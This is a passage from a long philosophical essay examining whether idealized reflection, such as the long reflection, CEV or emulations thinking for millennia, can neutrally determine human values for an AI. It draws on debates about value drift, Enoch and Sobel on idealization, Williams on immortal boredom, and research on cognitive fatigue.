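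*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues against the emphasis on time. The human flaws it lists include being bad at philosophy without realizing it, caring a great deal about status while rarely discussing it, and being easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. More centuries of thinking by people with these flaws might not help, because they might take a wrong path that humanity cannot leave, or become overconfident and stop early. The essay expresses the hope that humans have somehow made progress over a very long time despite these flaws, and so argues for preserving the environment in which that happened.

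Ord replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He thinks philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved morality over thousands of years in a very messy way, and he wants that process to continue. He would be cautious about formalizing it, because a formal procedure might be more likely to get stuck. Most of the designers in this dispute, by contrast, are looking for a procedure precise enough to give to an AI.

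The economist Robin Hanson rejects the plan in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). An encyclopedia entry, *Long reflection*, attributes to him and to Stocker the objection that humanity would have to make large, irreversible decisions before the reflection meant to settle them. For example, keeping the question of space settlement open for ten thousand years would mean stopping every group that wanted to leave during that time. That would probably require a very powerful world authority, and whether to create one is itself a question people would want to reflect on first.

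In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a defender of the long reflection attributes the disagreement to values, arguing that Hanson dislikes the plan because he does not want to make the distant future good by present standards. This may explain his attitude, but the objection about the order of decisions applies equally to someone who shares all of Ord's values.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This concern has some merit, because building things and running experiments regularly proves people wrong, and a society that gave them up for thousands of years might lose the habit of testing its beliefs. But narrower restrictions, such as a ban on leaving the solar system, would still allow people to do experiments in fields like chemistry.

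MacAskill has continued to work on these questions at Forethought, a research organization. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists the August 2025 series *Better Futures*, which includes *Convergence and Compromise*, written with Fin Moorhouse, and *Persistent Path-Dependence*. The essay *Viatopia* followed in January 2026. *Why viatopia is important* quotes his description of viatopia as a society with very little risk of catastrophe, where many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions through thoughtful reflection. This description sets conditions for the thinking but no number of years. Hanson's objection still applies, because keeping many futures possible means stopping people from closing them off.

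### Checks on every step

An obvious way to guard against a long process going wrong is to check each step before taking the next. The philosopher who imagined galaxy Joe considers a thorough version of this, in which ten copies of himself think for a thousand years and take only steps that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about each one for a thousand years.

He immediately asks why there should be only ten copies, or only a thousand years. The checkers could make mistakes too, so it seems safer to have someone check them. If the original reasoning has a hundred steps, checking it takes the copies a combined million years of thought. If each checker's reasoning also has a hundred steps, checking the checkers takes a billion. He pictures an army of ghostly Joes who can never move, because each is waiting for supervisors who are waiting for their own.

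On the theory he is examining, the output of the process is supposed to determine what is valuable for him. If a slightly longer process would give a different answer, he needs a reason to treat the shorter one's answer as final. He can't appeal to the correct answer, because the process was meant to define it. The time and effort of a longer process don't give him that reason, since the process is hypothetical and nobody has to run it. He is asking neither for certainty nor for a process that merely does better than he would alone.

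The regress is therefore much more damaging to a definition of value than to a practical plan. Engineers could always inspect a bridge once more, but they stop when another inspection is unlikely to find anything important. The same rule could work for reflection if each further layer of checking changed the answer less than the one before, and the philosopher allows that this might happen. But bridge inspectors know what counts as a failure, while copies checking a change in their own values may share whatever made the change attractive. If they do, adding more layers won't make them any more likely to reject it.

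In another online exchange, a defender of indirect normativity suggested that the idealized people could handle this themselves by quarantining part of the process and studying it from outside, and would then catch any failure that people today can foresee. A critic answered that they might think of the problem too late, after they had altered themselves. The critic argued that people today understand the pressures on their own judgment better than those on a simulated successor's, and agree more with their present values than with those a successor might have. The critic would therefore have people today settle as much as they can about values before the process begins, and leave the technical problems to their successors.

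## How to tell a corrected mistake from a changed value, and an improved mind from an altered one

Anyone who checks a step of reflection has to know what to look for. Fred's switch from box A to box B obviously corrects a mistake, and a drug that made him want to eat bricks obviously would not. People disagree about whether other changes are learning or manipulation.

The philosopher who imagined galaxy Joe gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care about other people only when it serves their own interests. Nora, an altruist who gives away a fifth of her income, is dismayed to learn that the novel would convert her too. It contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic, and she doesn't normally avoid books. She now thinks the novel would brainwash her, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. A procedure that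 gives people all the relevant information must either include the novel or leave it out, so its designers have to decide which of these two judgments is right.

### Five tests for a corrected mistake

The simplest test is whether the change follows from a new fact and an old goal. Fred's does, because he wanted the diamond all along and then learned where it was. This test is safe but strict. The woman who judged outcomes by average well-being switched to total well-being when she discovered that, on her theory, adding a happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is even happier. She learned what her theory implies, but she had no older goal of trusting her intuitions over her theories, so her switch fails the test, although many people would call it a correction.

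The test is too easy to pass if the old goal is vague. Bill's brother could say that he had always wanted a meaningful life and discovered that the sect offered one. Almost any conversion passes if the convert is allowed to describe his old goal after converting, so someone would have to write the goal down beforehand and decide how specific it must be.

Under another test, a change corrects a mistake if the person would have approved of it beforehand, had someone explained it to her. This resembles Yudkowsky's measure of distance, but it gives the wrong answer for people who care little about the truth. The philosopher imagines someone who, given the chance, would alter himself to end all inquiry and keep his comforting falsehoods forever. He would approve of every change and end up with more mistakes than he started with.

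Nora's verdict also depends on the length of the explanation, because a long enough explanation would cause the change it describes. She would reject the change if she heard a one-paragraph summary. But the full explanation of why egoism appeals to the novel's readers is the novel itself, and if someone read her all of it, she would approve because it would have made her an egoist.

Approval after a change is much easier to get, and Bill's brother gave his sincerely. A man brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could remember the brainwashing as the day he finally understood what matters. The philosopher concludes that this kind of self-endorsement is too easy to get to serve as a test.

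People can also fail to approve of a real correction afterward. Suppose a man learns that his grandfather was a war criminal. He stops admiring his grandfather, but wishes for the rest of his life that nobody had told him. This was a correction, because his admiration rested on a false belief. Disapproval is better evidence of a changed value when the person regrets the new desire itself, as many addicts do, and not just the pain of finding something out.

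A more promising test came out of the philosopher's discussions with the researcher Carl Shulman. Persuasion is suspect if it would have worked for any message. If Bob is such a good orator that he could convince an audience of anything, his listeners shouldn't put much trust in what he convinces them of. With emulations, operators could check this directly. They could give a hundred copies of Nora the egoist novel, and give another hundred an equally skilful novel arguing that she should give away far more than she does. If each novel converts 80 readers, the skill of the writing is probably responsible, but if the egoist novel converts 80 and the other converts 5, the content makes a difference.

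A message can be dangerous because of its content, though. An idea might take hold of people because of what it is about, and it would pass the test because no substitute would have the same effect. Some ordinary attachments also fail the test. Most people who love the town they grew up in would have loved another town just as much if they had grown up there.

Even Fred can fail, because if he takes the helper's word that the diamond is in box B, he would presumably have believed the same helper about box A. His trust is reasonable because the helper is reliable. He can check what the helper told him by opening the box, whereas Nora has no comparable way to check.

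The last test is whether the person reaches the same result when she reads and experiences things in a different order. Nobody could try every order, but we could give each of a hundred copies of her a random one. If 3% of orders led to a different result, the copies would all agree only about 5% of the time. Agreement among the hundred would therefore be fairly good evidence that order hardly matters.

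But an idea that takes over every mind it reaches will also give the same result whatever order a person learns things in. The philosopher worries that a mind acquiring full information might always meet such an idea, whatever precautions it took. Good learning also often depends on order. Bill might have given up on music in the first month if his class had started with Beethoven's late quartets instead of Schubert's songs. His love of music would therefore fail the test, although it is a very clear case of growth.

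### Where the tests disagree

The philosopher describes a second doubtful case, which Shulman suggested. People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard bliss as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. Travel, fine food and romantic love produce the same kind of signals. Suppose Nora, who thinks many things matter more than pleasure, would change her mind after trying the machine.

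The table shows how all five tests apply to Fred's case and both of Nora's, assuming that the novel would convert Nora regardless of what she had read before and that no equally skilful novel could persuade her of the opposite view.

| Test | Fred switches to box B | Nora reads the novel | Nora tries the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact and old goal | Passes | Fails | Arguable, since she learns how the bliss feels |
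| Approval beforehand | Passes | Fails after a summary, passes after the whole book | Fails |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Would fail with a different message | Passes if he looks in the box, fails if he takes the helper's word | Passes | Fails, since the same signals could attach her to almost anything |
| Same result in a different order | Passes | Passes | Passes if the signals are strong enough |

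Nora's conversion by the novel passes three tests outright, but these passes don't outweigh the other results, because what a pass means depends on the test. If a new fact combined with an old goal explains a change, we can identify the mistake it corrected. If the change wouldn't have happened with a different message, or comes out the same in every order, this only rules out one kind of bad influence. Nora may still have had no mistake to correct.

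On a strict definition, the novel would cause value drift, because her altruism violated no standard she already held and she wouldn't endorse losing it. A defender of the novel could answer that she did hold such a standard, which was to live by whatever picture of life she finds most compelling after an honest look. Perhaps she did, but this describes her old goal so loosely that the bliss machine would satisfy it too.

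A cautious designer could require a change to pass every test. Fred could then have his diamond, as long as he looked in the box, but Bill would have to do without music because none of his original goals led him to it. The procedure would do little more than correct factual mistakes.

Some people would advise Nora to read the novel anyway, as part of a wider wager on reflection. If all honest ways of reflecting lead to the same values, she loses something important by keeping her current ones. If they lead to different values, no result is better than another, so she loses nothing by following one of them. A commenter on the philosopher's essay rejects the second half because someone with firm convictions can lose them, which is a real loss by her present standards. The wager makes sense mainly for people whose values are still unformed.

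The commenter suggests that people like Nora use a procedure they are fairly confident won't change their thinking drastically. She could hold her altruism fixed and reflect on what she is unsure about, such as how much animals matter. This is sensible advice for Nora, but a confident bigot could just as easily follow it and hold his bigotry fixed.

### Which changes to a mind are improvements

A procedure can change the person instead of choosing what they read. Yudkowsky's definition of thinking faster includes having extra neurons, and other proposals would make people calmer or more empathetic. These changes sound appealing, but it is less clear whether a designer could defend them without already having a view about what is valuable.

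Better memory is the easiest change to defend as an improvement. A person will probably do worse at whatever she wants to do if she forgets what she has learned, and an examiner with no moral opinions can check her recall against a written record. But people remember injuries as well as facts, and they often forgive partly because the memory fades. Someone who remembered every insult as sharply as on the day it happened might forgive much less, and whether her judgment would then be better depends on how valuable forgiveness is.

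Faster inference, meaning drawing more conclusions from the same beliefs, also seems neutral, and an examiner could measure it with arithmetic problems. But a faster reasoner will find more contradictions among her values and must decide what to do about them. If she treats consistency as a rule without exceptions, she will drop values that a slower person would have kept. The philosopher asks why consistency should eliminate other values when it could be just one of the many things a person cares about.

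Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, is similarly sceptical that contradictory preferences are very bad even when they lead to no clear harm. The woman with the circular preferences lost $30 by trading her tickets, but a quicker version of her would foresee the circle. She could pay $10 to exchange her New York ticket for the Los Angeles one, then refuse all further trades and keep her three preferences. She would have a ticket she likes better than her first one, and nobody could exploit her. In her case, better reasoning lets her avoid the larger loss and gives her no reason to remove the inconsistency.

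The man under the boulder needs calm to save his own life. Fred also has a reason to want it, since he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Both men already hold a standard by which their strong emotion is a problem. In other cases there may be no such standard. A woman who reads about a massacre may be furious that evening and only mildly sorry a week later. A designer would need a view about how bad massacres are before calling the second reaction more accurate.

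One suggestion for avoiding such judgments is to find out what helps people on questions with known answers, then use the same conditions and methods for questions of value. For instance, if people make fewer arithmetic mistakes when they are calm, they should also be calm when they think about massacres. The philosopher objects that simplicity may be a virtue in a scientific theory because the truth in science is often simple. If there is no independent truth about values, it is unclear why a method's success at finding truths elsewhere is a reason to use it on questions of value.

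"Empathy" covers both knowing what other people feel and being moved by it. Better knowledge of others' feelings is easy to defend as an improvement, since an observer can guess what someone is feeling and then ask. But a person can know exactly what others feel and still be cruel. The woman who wants her colleague to suffer might enjoy his misery more if she could sense it exactly. To make sure that greater empathy made her kinder, designers would have to change how she responds to suffering, which would give her a value she did not have. Most people would welcome that change, but their reason would be that they already think kindness is good.

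Imagining options vividly can add more than information, because the person also has to divide her attention between them. The accuracy of what she imagines is fairly neutral, since she can later compare it with the reality. How she divides her attention is less neutral. Suppose the man who is tempted by the piano would save two people by donating instead, and has an hour to imagine the results. If he gives the two options equal time, he spends half an hour on the piano. If he gives each of the three people affected equal time, he spends 20 minutes on himself and his piano. He could also divide the hour in proportion to the days of life affected. Playing 300 evenings a year for 30 years comes to 9,000 evenings, and if the two strangers each live another 50 years, they gain about 36,500 days between them, so the piano gets about 12 minutes. These divisions might well lead him to different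 decisions, and each depends on an opinion about how much other people should count.

### No standard way to enlarge a person

Even if designers agreed on the right traits, they would have to decide how much of each to add. Ngo's objection to extrapolation is that there is no canonical way to scale a human up. A chess program comes closer to having one, because its owners can let it search more moves ahead without changing its objective, which is to win. A person who was in some sense twice as clever might have twice the working memory, or might follow two trains of thought at once. These two versions of the person might disagree about what matters, and both would have a claim to be the original person's wiser self.

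Her past doesn't settle which of them is right. Many larger minds could agree with everything she has thought so far and still disagree with each other on the next question. Similarly, the sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles, but with 7 if the gaps grow by one. This matters more for enlarging a brain to the size of a galaxy than for making small changes, because almost everything in the galaxy-sized mind would have to come from whoever built it.

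Ngo adds that even if idealized reflection is a coherent idea, the idealized self still faces the same problem. That self might find Ngo's arguments convincing and decide that its moral intuitions cannot all be satisfied.

In an online discussion of CEV, one defender replied that people already have preferences about how to reflect. They trust some kinds of thinking more than others, and the procedure can apply these preferences to the rest of what they want. The result should be at least as coherent as the person is now. Designers could start with these preferences. Nora, for example, could ask for a better memory and tell them not to change her sympathies.

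The philosopher sees two difficulties with using people's present preferences to choose the procedure. First, those preferences may also conflict. A person who is torn about how to reflect is like a group that cannot agree on a voting method. The group can't settle the question by voting, because it would first have to agree on how to vote. Second, if present preferences determine which procedure is right, they can never be mistaken. Suppose Nora's favourite procedure would lead her to give up her friends. She might reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the procedure, but she could not if her present approval of it had already settled the matter.

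### The watch and the ice cream

Enoch's objection to idealizing desires gives a more general reason to doubt that anyone can say which changes are improvements. He argues against subjectivism, the view that a person's desires make things good for her. In Sobel's summary of *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch considers a man who looks at his watch to find out the time. It makes sense for the man to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because there is a true time and these steps make the watch more likely to show it. But if the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and he would have no reason to charge the battery.

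Enoch argues that a subjectivist is in this second position. If desires make things good, there is no further truth for improved desires to match, so it is unclear what makes them improved. The subjectivist could base what is good on people's actual desires instead, but then it would be good for the man in Williams's example to drink the petrol he mistakes for gin.

Enoch considers other ways to justify the improvements. Idealized desires give more believable answers, but he thinks a theory needs more support than that. People also try to imagine an option more fully before they decide whether it would be good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in an independent value that a fuller picture helps them detect. He concedes that his arguments don't count against a subjectivist who openly revises the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Sobel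 points out that many leading subjectivists offered their theories in this spirit, so Enoch has conceded more than he might seem to.

Sobel's main reply is his ice-cream test. It gives improved desires an independent truth to match, but that truth is about what each flavour is like for the taster, not about value. The testers can run the test double-blind, so they don't need to decide in advance which flavour ought to win.

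He also rejects Enoch's claim that subjectivists should naturally start from actual desires. Enoch thinks they must because a person's good would otherwise be alien to her. But starting from actual desires would give authority even to those she feels alienated from. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream if she tried it has little reason to find it alien, and visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat.

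Sobel's reply is a good answer to the charge that subjectivists have no reason to improve desires at all, but it justifies rather few improvements. It supports correcting false beliefs and imagining options accurately. It supports calming people only when a strong mood distorts their view of what an option would be like, and it doesn't support making them kinder or forcing their preferences to be consistent. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't be relied on to give an accurate forecast of what an option would be like, and he had argued in 1994 that nobody could have such a forecast for every possible life.

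An accurate forecast also leaves some conflicts unresolved. The man whose beliefs about the drowning child and the distant one are inconsistent may already know what it is like to ruin a suit or to drown.

Nora gets more help from it. The novel presumably portrays a life lived for oneself, and people who live that way can report what it is like. If most of them are lonelier than the characters in the book, her conversion would rest on a false picture, and by Sobel's standard it would not count. If the portrayal is accurate, she has learned about an option she had never seriously considered, and her reaction deserves some weight. She may still decide that an accurate picture of a pleasant life is no reason to stop helping strangers.

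Another philosopher answers Enoch with a comparison to colour. Even if nothing is red apart from how it looks to people, a white wall needn't become red whenever someone switches on a red lamp, because its colour could depend on how it looks in good conditions. Values could likewise depend on how people respond in good conditions. The comparison shows that idealizing responses is coherent, but it helps a designer less. People broadly agree that daylight is better than a red lamp for judging colours, whereas Nora and the novel's admirers disagree about which conditions are good for judging how to live.

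In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch answered Sobel and returned to the observation that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of those people's actual responses. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks critics and defenders have both overlooked the different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. On his view, subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Distinguishing these roles is useful whichever theory is right, because a good argument for giving Fred an accurate picture of two boxes does not justify deciding which of a person's conflicting values should survive.

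### What would settle the dispute

Philosophers usually ask whether there are objective facts about what people should do. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) suggests asking instead how much people's beliefs about this converge or diverge as they come to understand the world better. Framed this way, much of the disagreement becomes something evidence could bear on. If every reasonable way of enlarging Nora's mind led to the same values, it would hardly matter that none of those ways was canonical.

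With emulations, researchers could, at least in principle, take people with very different values, make many copies of each, and put the copies through different procedures. Some copies would get more memory and others faster inference, and all would read the same books in different orders. The experiment would show whether copies of the same person agreed with one another, and whether copies of different people did.

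| | Different people end up with different values | Different people end up with the same values |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies of one person agree whatever the procedure** | The starting person determines the result | Everyone learned the same thing, or gave in to the same pull |
| **Copies of one person disagree when the procedures differ** | The person and the procedure both matter | The procedure determines the result |

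The neutrality claim fits best in the top left. Copies of Nora would agree with one another, and so would copies of a committed egoist, but the two groups would still differ because they began with different values. In the bottom right, everyone who went through a given procedure would end up with the same values, whatever they had cared about before. If an AI followed those values, its behavior would depend on the designers' choice of procedure and hardly at all on the people who went through it.

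The top right would be the hardest to interpret. If Nora and the egoist end up in complete agreement, at least one of them has changed a great deal, and the experiment alone doesn't show whether the change corrected a mistake. The operators could learn more by replacing the arguments that persuaded the copies with equally skilful arguments for other conclusions. If the copies still reached the original agreement, the original arguments probably didn't cause it. Agreement would also do little to settle Enoch and Sobel's dispute, because people might agree either because they had all detected an independent value or because well-informed people have similar desires.

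Designers need not agree beforehand on which traits are improvements. They could give some copies extra empathy, leave others as they were and compare the results. If both groups reached the same values, the designers would have little reason to argue about whether to add empathy. If the groups reached different values, the designers would know how much the outcome depended on adding it, and they would have to defend that choice on moral grounds.

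## Whether boredom and fatigue are faults to remove

An emulation that starts thinking about ethics for 10,000 years will probably want a rest within the first day, and may want to do something else altogether within the first ten years. If the designers leave her able to get tired and bored, this will affect which questions she examines and when she stops, and she may call a question settled because she is sick of it. If the designers remove both states, she can carry on, but she will be unlike the people whose values she is working out. They often get tired and bored, and this has shaped what they want, including holidays and songs they haven't heard before.

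Boredom could strongly affect when she stops. In *Life Is Good*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher John Martin Fischer describes a choice that Thomas Nagel imagined. Every Monday morning, a healthy person decides whether to live for another week or die painlessly in a few minutes. Fischer would choose the extra week every time, which he says amounts to choosing to live forever.

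Suppose the emulation decides each Monday whether to go on reflecting. There are about 522,000 Mondays in 10,000 years. If she has one chance in 10,000 each week of being fed up enough to quit, she will last about 190 years on average. For her to have an even chance of finishing, her weekly chance of quitting would have to be about one in 750,000. The designers could require her to give the same answer four Mondays running, which would filter out passing moods but not lasting boredom.

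### Elina Makropulos at 342

Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) is about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She is 42 when her father gives her an elixir of life. At 342 she is still physically 42, but she has become bored and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thinks any human being who lived long enough would end up like her.

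Fischer (2016) sets out Williams's argument as a dilemma in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish translation of his 1994 essay *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*. If Elina's character stays the same, eventually everything that could happen to a woman like her and mean something to her will have happened. If her character changes, she would still be alive, but her later life would serve aims she doesn't have now. That life would not be hers in the way she cares about, and it is unclear why she should want it.

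This argument is awkward for anyone who accepts the neutrality claim, because it implies that a thinker will get bored if her values stay fixed. She could escape boredom by coming to care about new things, but then her answer might no longer reflect the values she started with.

Williams also considers someone who, much like the emulation, spends eternity absorbed in intellectual inquiry. He doubts she would find it as fulfilling as a scholar does now if she could never do anything else. He also criticizes an idea that Stuart Hampshire found in Spinoza and Freud, that free thought releases people from desires and judgments that come from unconscious memories. Williams thinks these unconscious motives are part of the self, so a thinker who got rid of them would lose herself as well. An idealization procedure that removed every unexamined influence would do much the same. Few people would miss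 Fred's unacknowledged hatred of Steve, but most people's affection for their brothers and sisters also comes largely from things they can't remember.

Fischer answers that people who lose themselves in their work are merely thinking about something other than themselves, and that the experiences are still theirs. He seems right, but this only shows that the same woman is doing the thinking, and she can still come to care about different things.

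### Pleasures that can be repeated

Fischer's main reply is that Williams asks too much of an endless life, writing as if it would need one activity that was absorbing at every moment. Ordinary lives include long stretches of boredom and pain, and people still consider them worth living, so Fischer sees no reason to hold a longer life to a higher standard.

Fischer also thinks Williams overlooks repeatable pleasures, which a person enjoys fully and later wants again. Other pleasures are self-exhausting. A man who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove that he can, feel deeply satisfied and never want to climb anything again. Fischer's favourite repeatable pleasure is Bach's second partita for solo violin. Someone who listened to it once a month for 10,000 years would hear it 120,000 times. Fischer sees no reason for the pleasure to run out if it is part of a suitable mixture,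 though nobody has any evidence about what happens after that many hearings.

Moral reflection seems to include both kinds. Once a woman has decided whether she may eat meat, she has no wish to decide again, but she may enjoy arguing about ethics with friends indefinitely. It would be fine for her to lose interest because she had answered every question, but the danger is that she loses interest before then. *Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) describes one reply to Williams, which is that some desires are inexhaustible, such as a scientist's desire to discover how the universe works. Ethics might be as inexhaustible as physics, but someone who has heard the same two arguments about strangers' interests for eighty years could reasonably doubt it.

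In *Life Is Good*, Fischer imagines studying physics forever, with breaks for walks, dinners, films and the piano. After a few days away he goes back to physics refreshed. Breaks like these would probably work better for the emulation than uninterrupted thinking. But if she spends one day in five on ethics, she spends 8,000 of 10,000 years on other things, and those may change her values too.

Ethics can also spoil repeatable pleasures. Fischer tells the story of André, who loves goose liver so much that he stays three extra days in a small Alpine town to eat a perfectly cooked serving every evening. Fischer added in a note that he learned how cruelly producers treat the geese only after publishing the essay, and would not have told the story if he had known. Someone who spent 10,000 years asking what is wrong with the things she enjoys might have fewer pleasures left to relieve her boredom.

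Fischer thinks a person can value a future in which her character has changed, as long as it changed through her own reflection on her experiences and not through something like brainwashing or deception. For example, a woman who thrives in Manhattan can foresee that she will one day prefer somewhere warm and safe, and she doesn't regard that future as worse than death.

That is enough to answer Williams, because Fischer only has to show that some changes would be better than dying. Extrapolation proposals need much more, because the woman can look forward to her retirement without letting her eighty-year-old self choose where she lives now.

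A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. If Gorman is right, and a procedure let people reflect until they wanted to stop, most of the reflection would come from an unusual minority who could develop their views for thousands of years, while people who bore easily would stop after a few decades.

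### Forgetting instead

Designers could prevent boredom by limiting an emulation's memory, without changing its capacity for boredom. In *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), a character explains that carp remember only about thirty seconds, so each lap of their small pool surprises them. A person with a bad enough memory could repeatedly meet an old friend as if for the first time.

An operator could keep an emulation from ever being bored by resetting her to the same morning every day and having her leave notes for the next day's copy. No copy would ever have been thinking for more than a day. But the notes would soon become unmanageable. If each copy writes one page and takes two minutes to read a page, the notes from the first year alone take about twelve hours to read. After that, someone has to summarize them, and that person decides what she remembers of her own reflection. Christiano's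 HCH scheme has a similar limit.

### A taste for new things

Yudkowsky thinks boredom is worth keeping for its own sake. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he lists it, along with sympathy and consciousness, as one of the three human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. He thinks people shouldn't get bored with very simple things that support everything else, such as breathing, or with very general things bound up with who they are, such as thinking or caring about minds. They should get bored with what lies in between, such as playing one level of a video game forever, even if the colours change slightly each time. He suggests that something is new, roughly, if it can teach a person something her earlier insights did not cover.

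By this standard, the long thinker should never tire of weighing reasons or caring about other people, but should tire of an argument once she has nothing left to learn from it. Yudkowsky imagines a researcher who gets bored with changing his beliefs in response to evidence and decides to believe whatever he reads on an internet message board, which would be disastrous for someone reflecting on ethics.

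Yudkowsky argues that a good thinker does not need boredom in order to explore. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would spend some of its resources looking for better ways to make them, and would look less as it found fewer improvements. It would then repeat the best method without getting bored. Evolution may have given humans boredom to make them explore, but humans now want new things for their own sake.

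The designers therefore have reason to worry about what the emulation will conclude. Suppose they remove her boredom so that she can concentrate, and then ask her what people should do with the universe. She might recommend that everyone play the best level of the best game ever made, forever. A person who could still be bored would probably be appalled. By removing her boredom, the designers also removed part of what she was supposed to report.

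She might avoid the mistake by remembering that people get bored. Railton's adviser can want French lessons for his actual self, and a thinker who is never bored can likewise want variety for people who do get bored. This reply is good for the first few years but less convincing after several thousand. By then she might see boredom as most adults see a childhood fear of the dark, as something she knows she felt but no longer takes very seriously.

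Yudkowsky's case is weaker as a defence of the boredom people actually have. He says that human boredom probably responds to cruder things, such as predictability and how much effort a task seems to take, and that he is mainly concerned with how boredom ought to work in the long run. He also thinks a mind that edits itself could reasonably exempt some levels of self-observation from boredom. He is therefore recommending an improved form of boredom, which a designer would have to defend like any other improvement.

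Other people might not want it. One commenter on the essay asked whether this was Yudkowsky's own idea of boring rather than humanity's, since many people are happy to win the same way year after year. Another contrasted players who enjoy thousands of rounds of *Mario Kart* with players who need the latest *Final Fantasy*. An idealization procedure that gave everyone the same taste for novelty would settle that disagreement without either group's input.

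Another commenter on the essay argues that removing boredom could change even which questions the emulation considers. The commenter sees boredom as a signal that a person's current activity has not recently served her other goals. Suppose the emulation cares about ten things and finds one of them, fairness, especially absorbing. Boredom would eventually send her back to the other nine. Without it, she might spend a century on fairness and forget why the others mattered.

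### Why thinking makes people tired

Fatigue looks like a more straightforward fault than boredom, because people sometimes value variety but hardly anyone values being too tired to think. Brandt's list of the defects that reflection can expose also includes the influence of a temporary motivational state. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) concluded that fatigue made people's preferences and strategies less stable. They compared choices about uncertain gains and losses before and after one group did 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work and another watched relaxing videos. More thinking can average out unstable choices, but it can't correct for fatigue that shifts them in the same direction every evening.

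Fatigue can also steer attention toward easier questions. *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest* (2014) proposes that the brain accumulates evidence of strain while people work, faster when the work is harder, and that people adjust how long they work to keep this evidence within set bounds. People in the experiments squeezed a handgrip, so applying the model to philosophy is a guess. Suppose strain rises by 4 points an hour on a hard moral question and by 1 point on an easy one, that the emulation stops at 10 points, and that rest lowers the strain by 4 points an hour until she resumes at 2. She would rest for two hours after every two hours of work on the hard question, but only after every eight hours on the easy one. If she set aside 100 hours for each, the hard question would get 50 hours of thought and the easy one 80.

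Whether designers could simply switch this off depends on what fatigue is, and researchers disagree about that.

The oldest of the three main accounts holds that self-control draws on a limited resource. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* associates this view with Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, and gives glucose as a possible example of the resource. The decline in self-control as the resource runs low is called ego depletion. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues tested it on 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. Participants did a hard or an easy version of a letter-spotting task, then another task that needed self-control. If the hard version had used up a resource, that group should have done worse on the second task. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), which means a random person from the hard group would do worse than a random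 person from the easy group about 51% of the time. Vohs and colleagues tried again in 2021 with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

These results count against the idea of a store that a few minutes' effort noticeably drains, but we can learn less from them about a full day of hard thinking. *Operational drift*, a critique of research on whether time in nature restores attention, similarly argues that tasks in that field lasting 5 to 10 minutes may only make people bored, which is a lapse of motivation, without making them fatigued, which is a limit on what they can do. It cites a meta-analysis in which only 29% of studies explicitly tired their participants first.

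Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) explain fatigue without assuming that a mental resource runs out. In their opportunity-cost model, as *Feeling the force* describes it, the growing sense of effort signals that a person could be doing something more rewarding. She can always daydream, for example, and a hard task leaves less room for that than an easy one, so she gives up more by doing it. If the reward for finishing is fixed, continuing becomes less and less worthwhile, and she withdraws effort. The model applies to fatigue from mental work and treats the effects of sleep deprivation separately.

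The third account is chemical. *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (Möller, 2022) describes an experiment in which Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022) had people work all day on tasks that demanded either a lot of mental control or a little. In several sessions, the researchers used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that estimates the concentration of chemicals in tissue. The high-demand group had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in mental control, but the groups did not differ in a comparison area involved in vision. Wiehler's group suggests that glutamate, which is potentially toxic, may build up outside the cells, and that the brain makes control more effortful because it has to recycle the excess.

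The comparison with the visual area is useful because a general effect of sitting in a laboratory all day would presumably have appeared there too. But the scan doesn't show how much of the glutamate is outside the cells, and the experiment doesn't show that the glutamate caused the fatigue.

A recent review, *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, proposes that the regulation of ions in the fluid between brain cells is involved in mental fatigue. It distinguishes feeling tired from measurably getting worse at a task. It describes findings that frontal activity can rise before performance falls, as if the brain were compensating. It also describes a finding that brain activity took several minutes to return to its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer when the task had been harder. A purely motivational signal could in principle vanish as soon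 as the task ended, so slow recovery is some evidence of a physical after-effect. The ion explanation is still a hypothesis.

### What designers could switch off

An emulation has no real glucose or glutamate, only numbers that represent them, and an operator could reset those numbers every hour. Whether this would prevent her fatigue without changing anything else about her depends on which account of fatigue is right.

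| What causes fatigue | What designers could do | What else would change |
|---|---|---|
| A resource runs low | Keep its simulated level constant | Probably little |
| Glutamate or another by-product builds up | Return it to its morning level | Little, unless the build-up also has a useful role |
| Other activities start to seem more worthwhile | Stop her comparing them, or make ethics more rewarding | What she thinks is worth her time |

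The chemical and resource accounts would both allow fatigue to be removed without changing the emulation's values, but the resource account has done badly in large tests, so the chemical account offers the best hope. The opportunity-cost account would not allow it. If she feels tired because she would rather see her friends, removing the feeling would make her care less about seeing them, or at least less able to notice that she cares. Leaving her with nothing else to do wouldn't help either, because she could still daydream.

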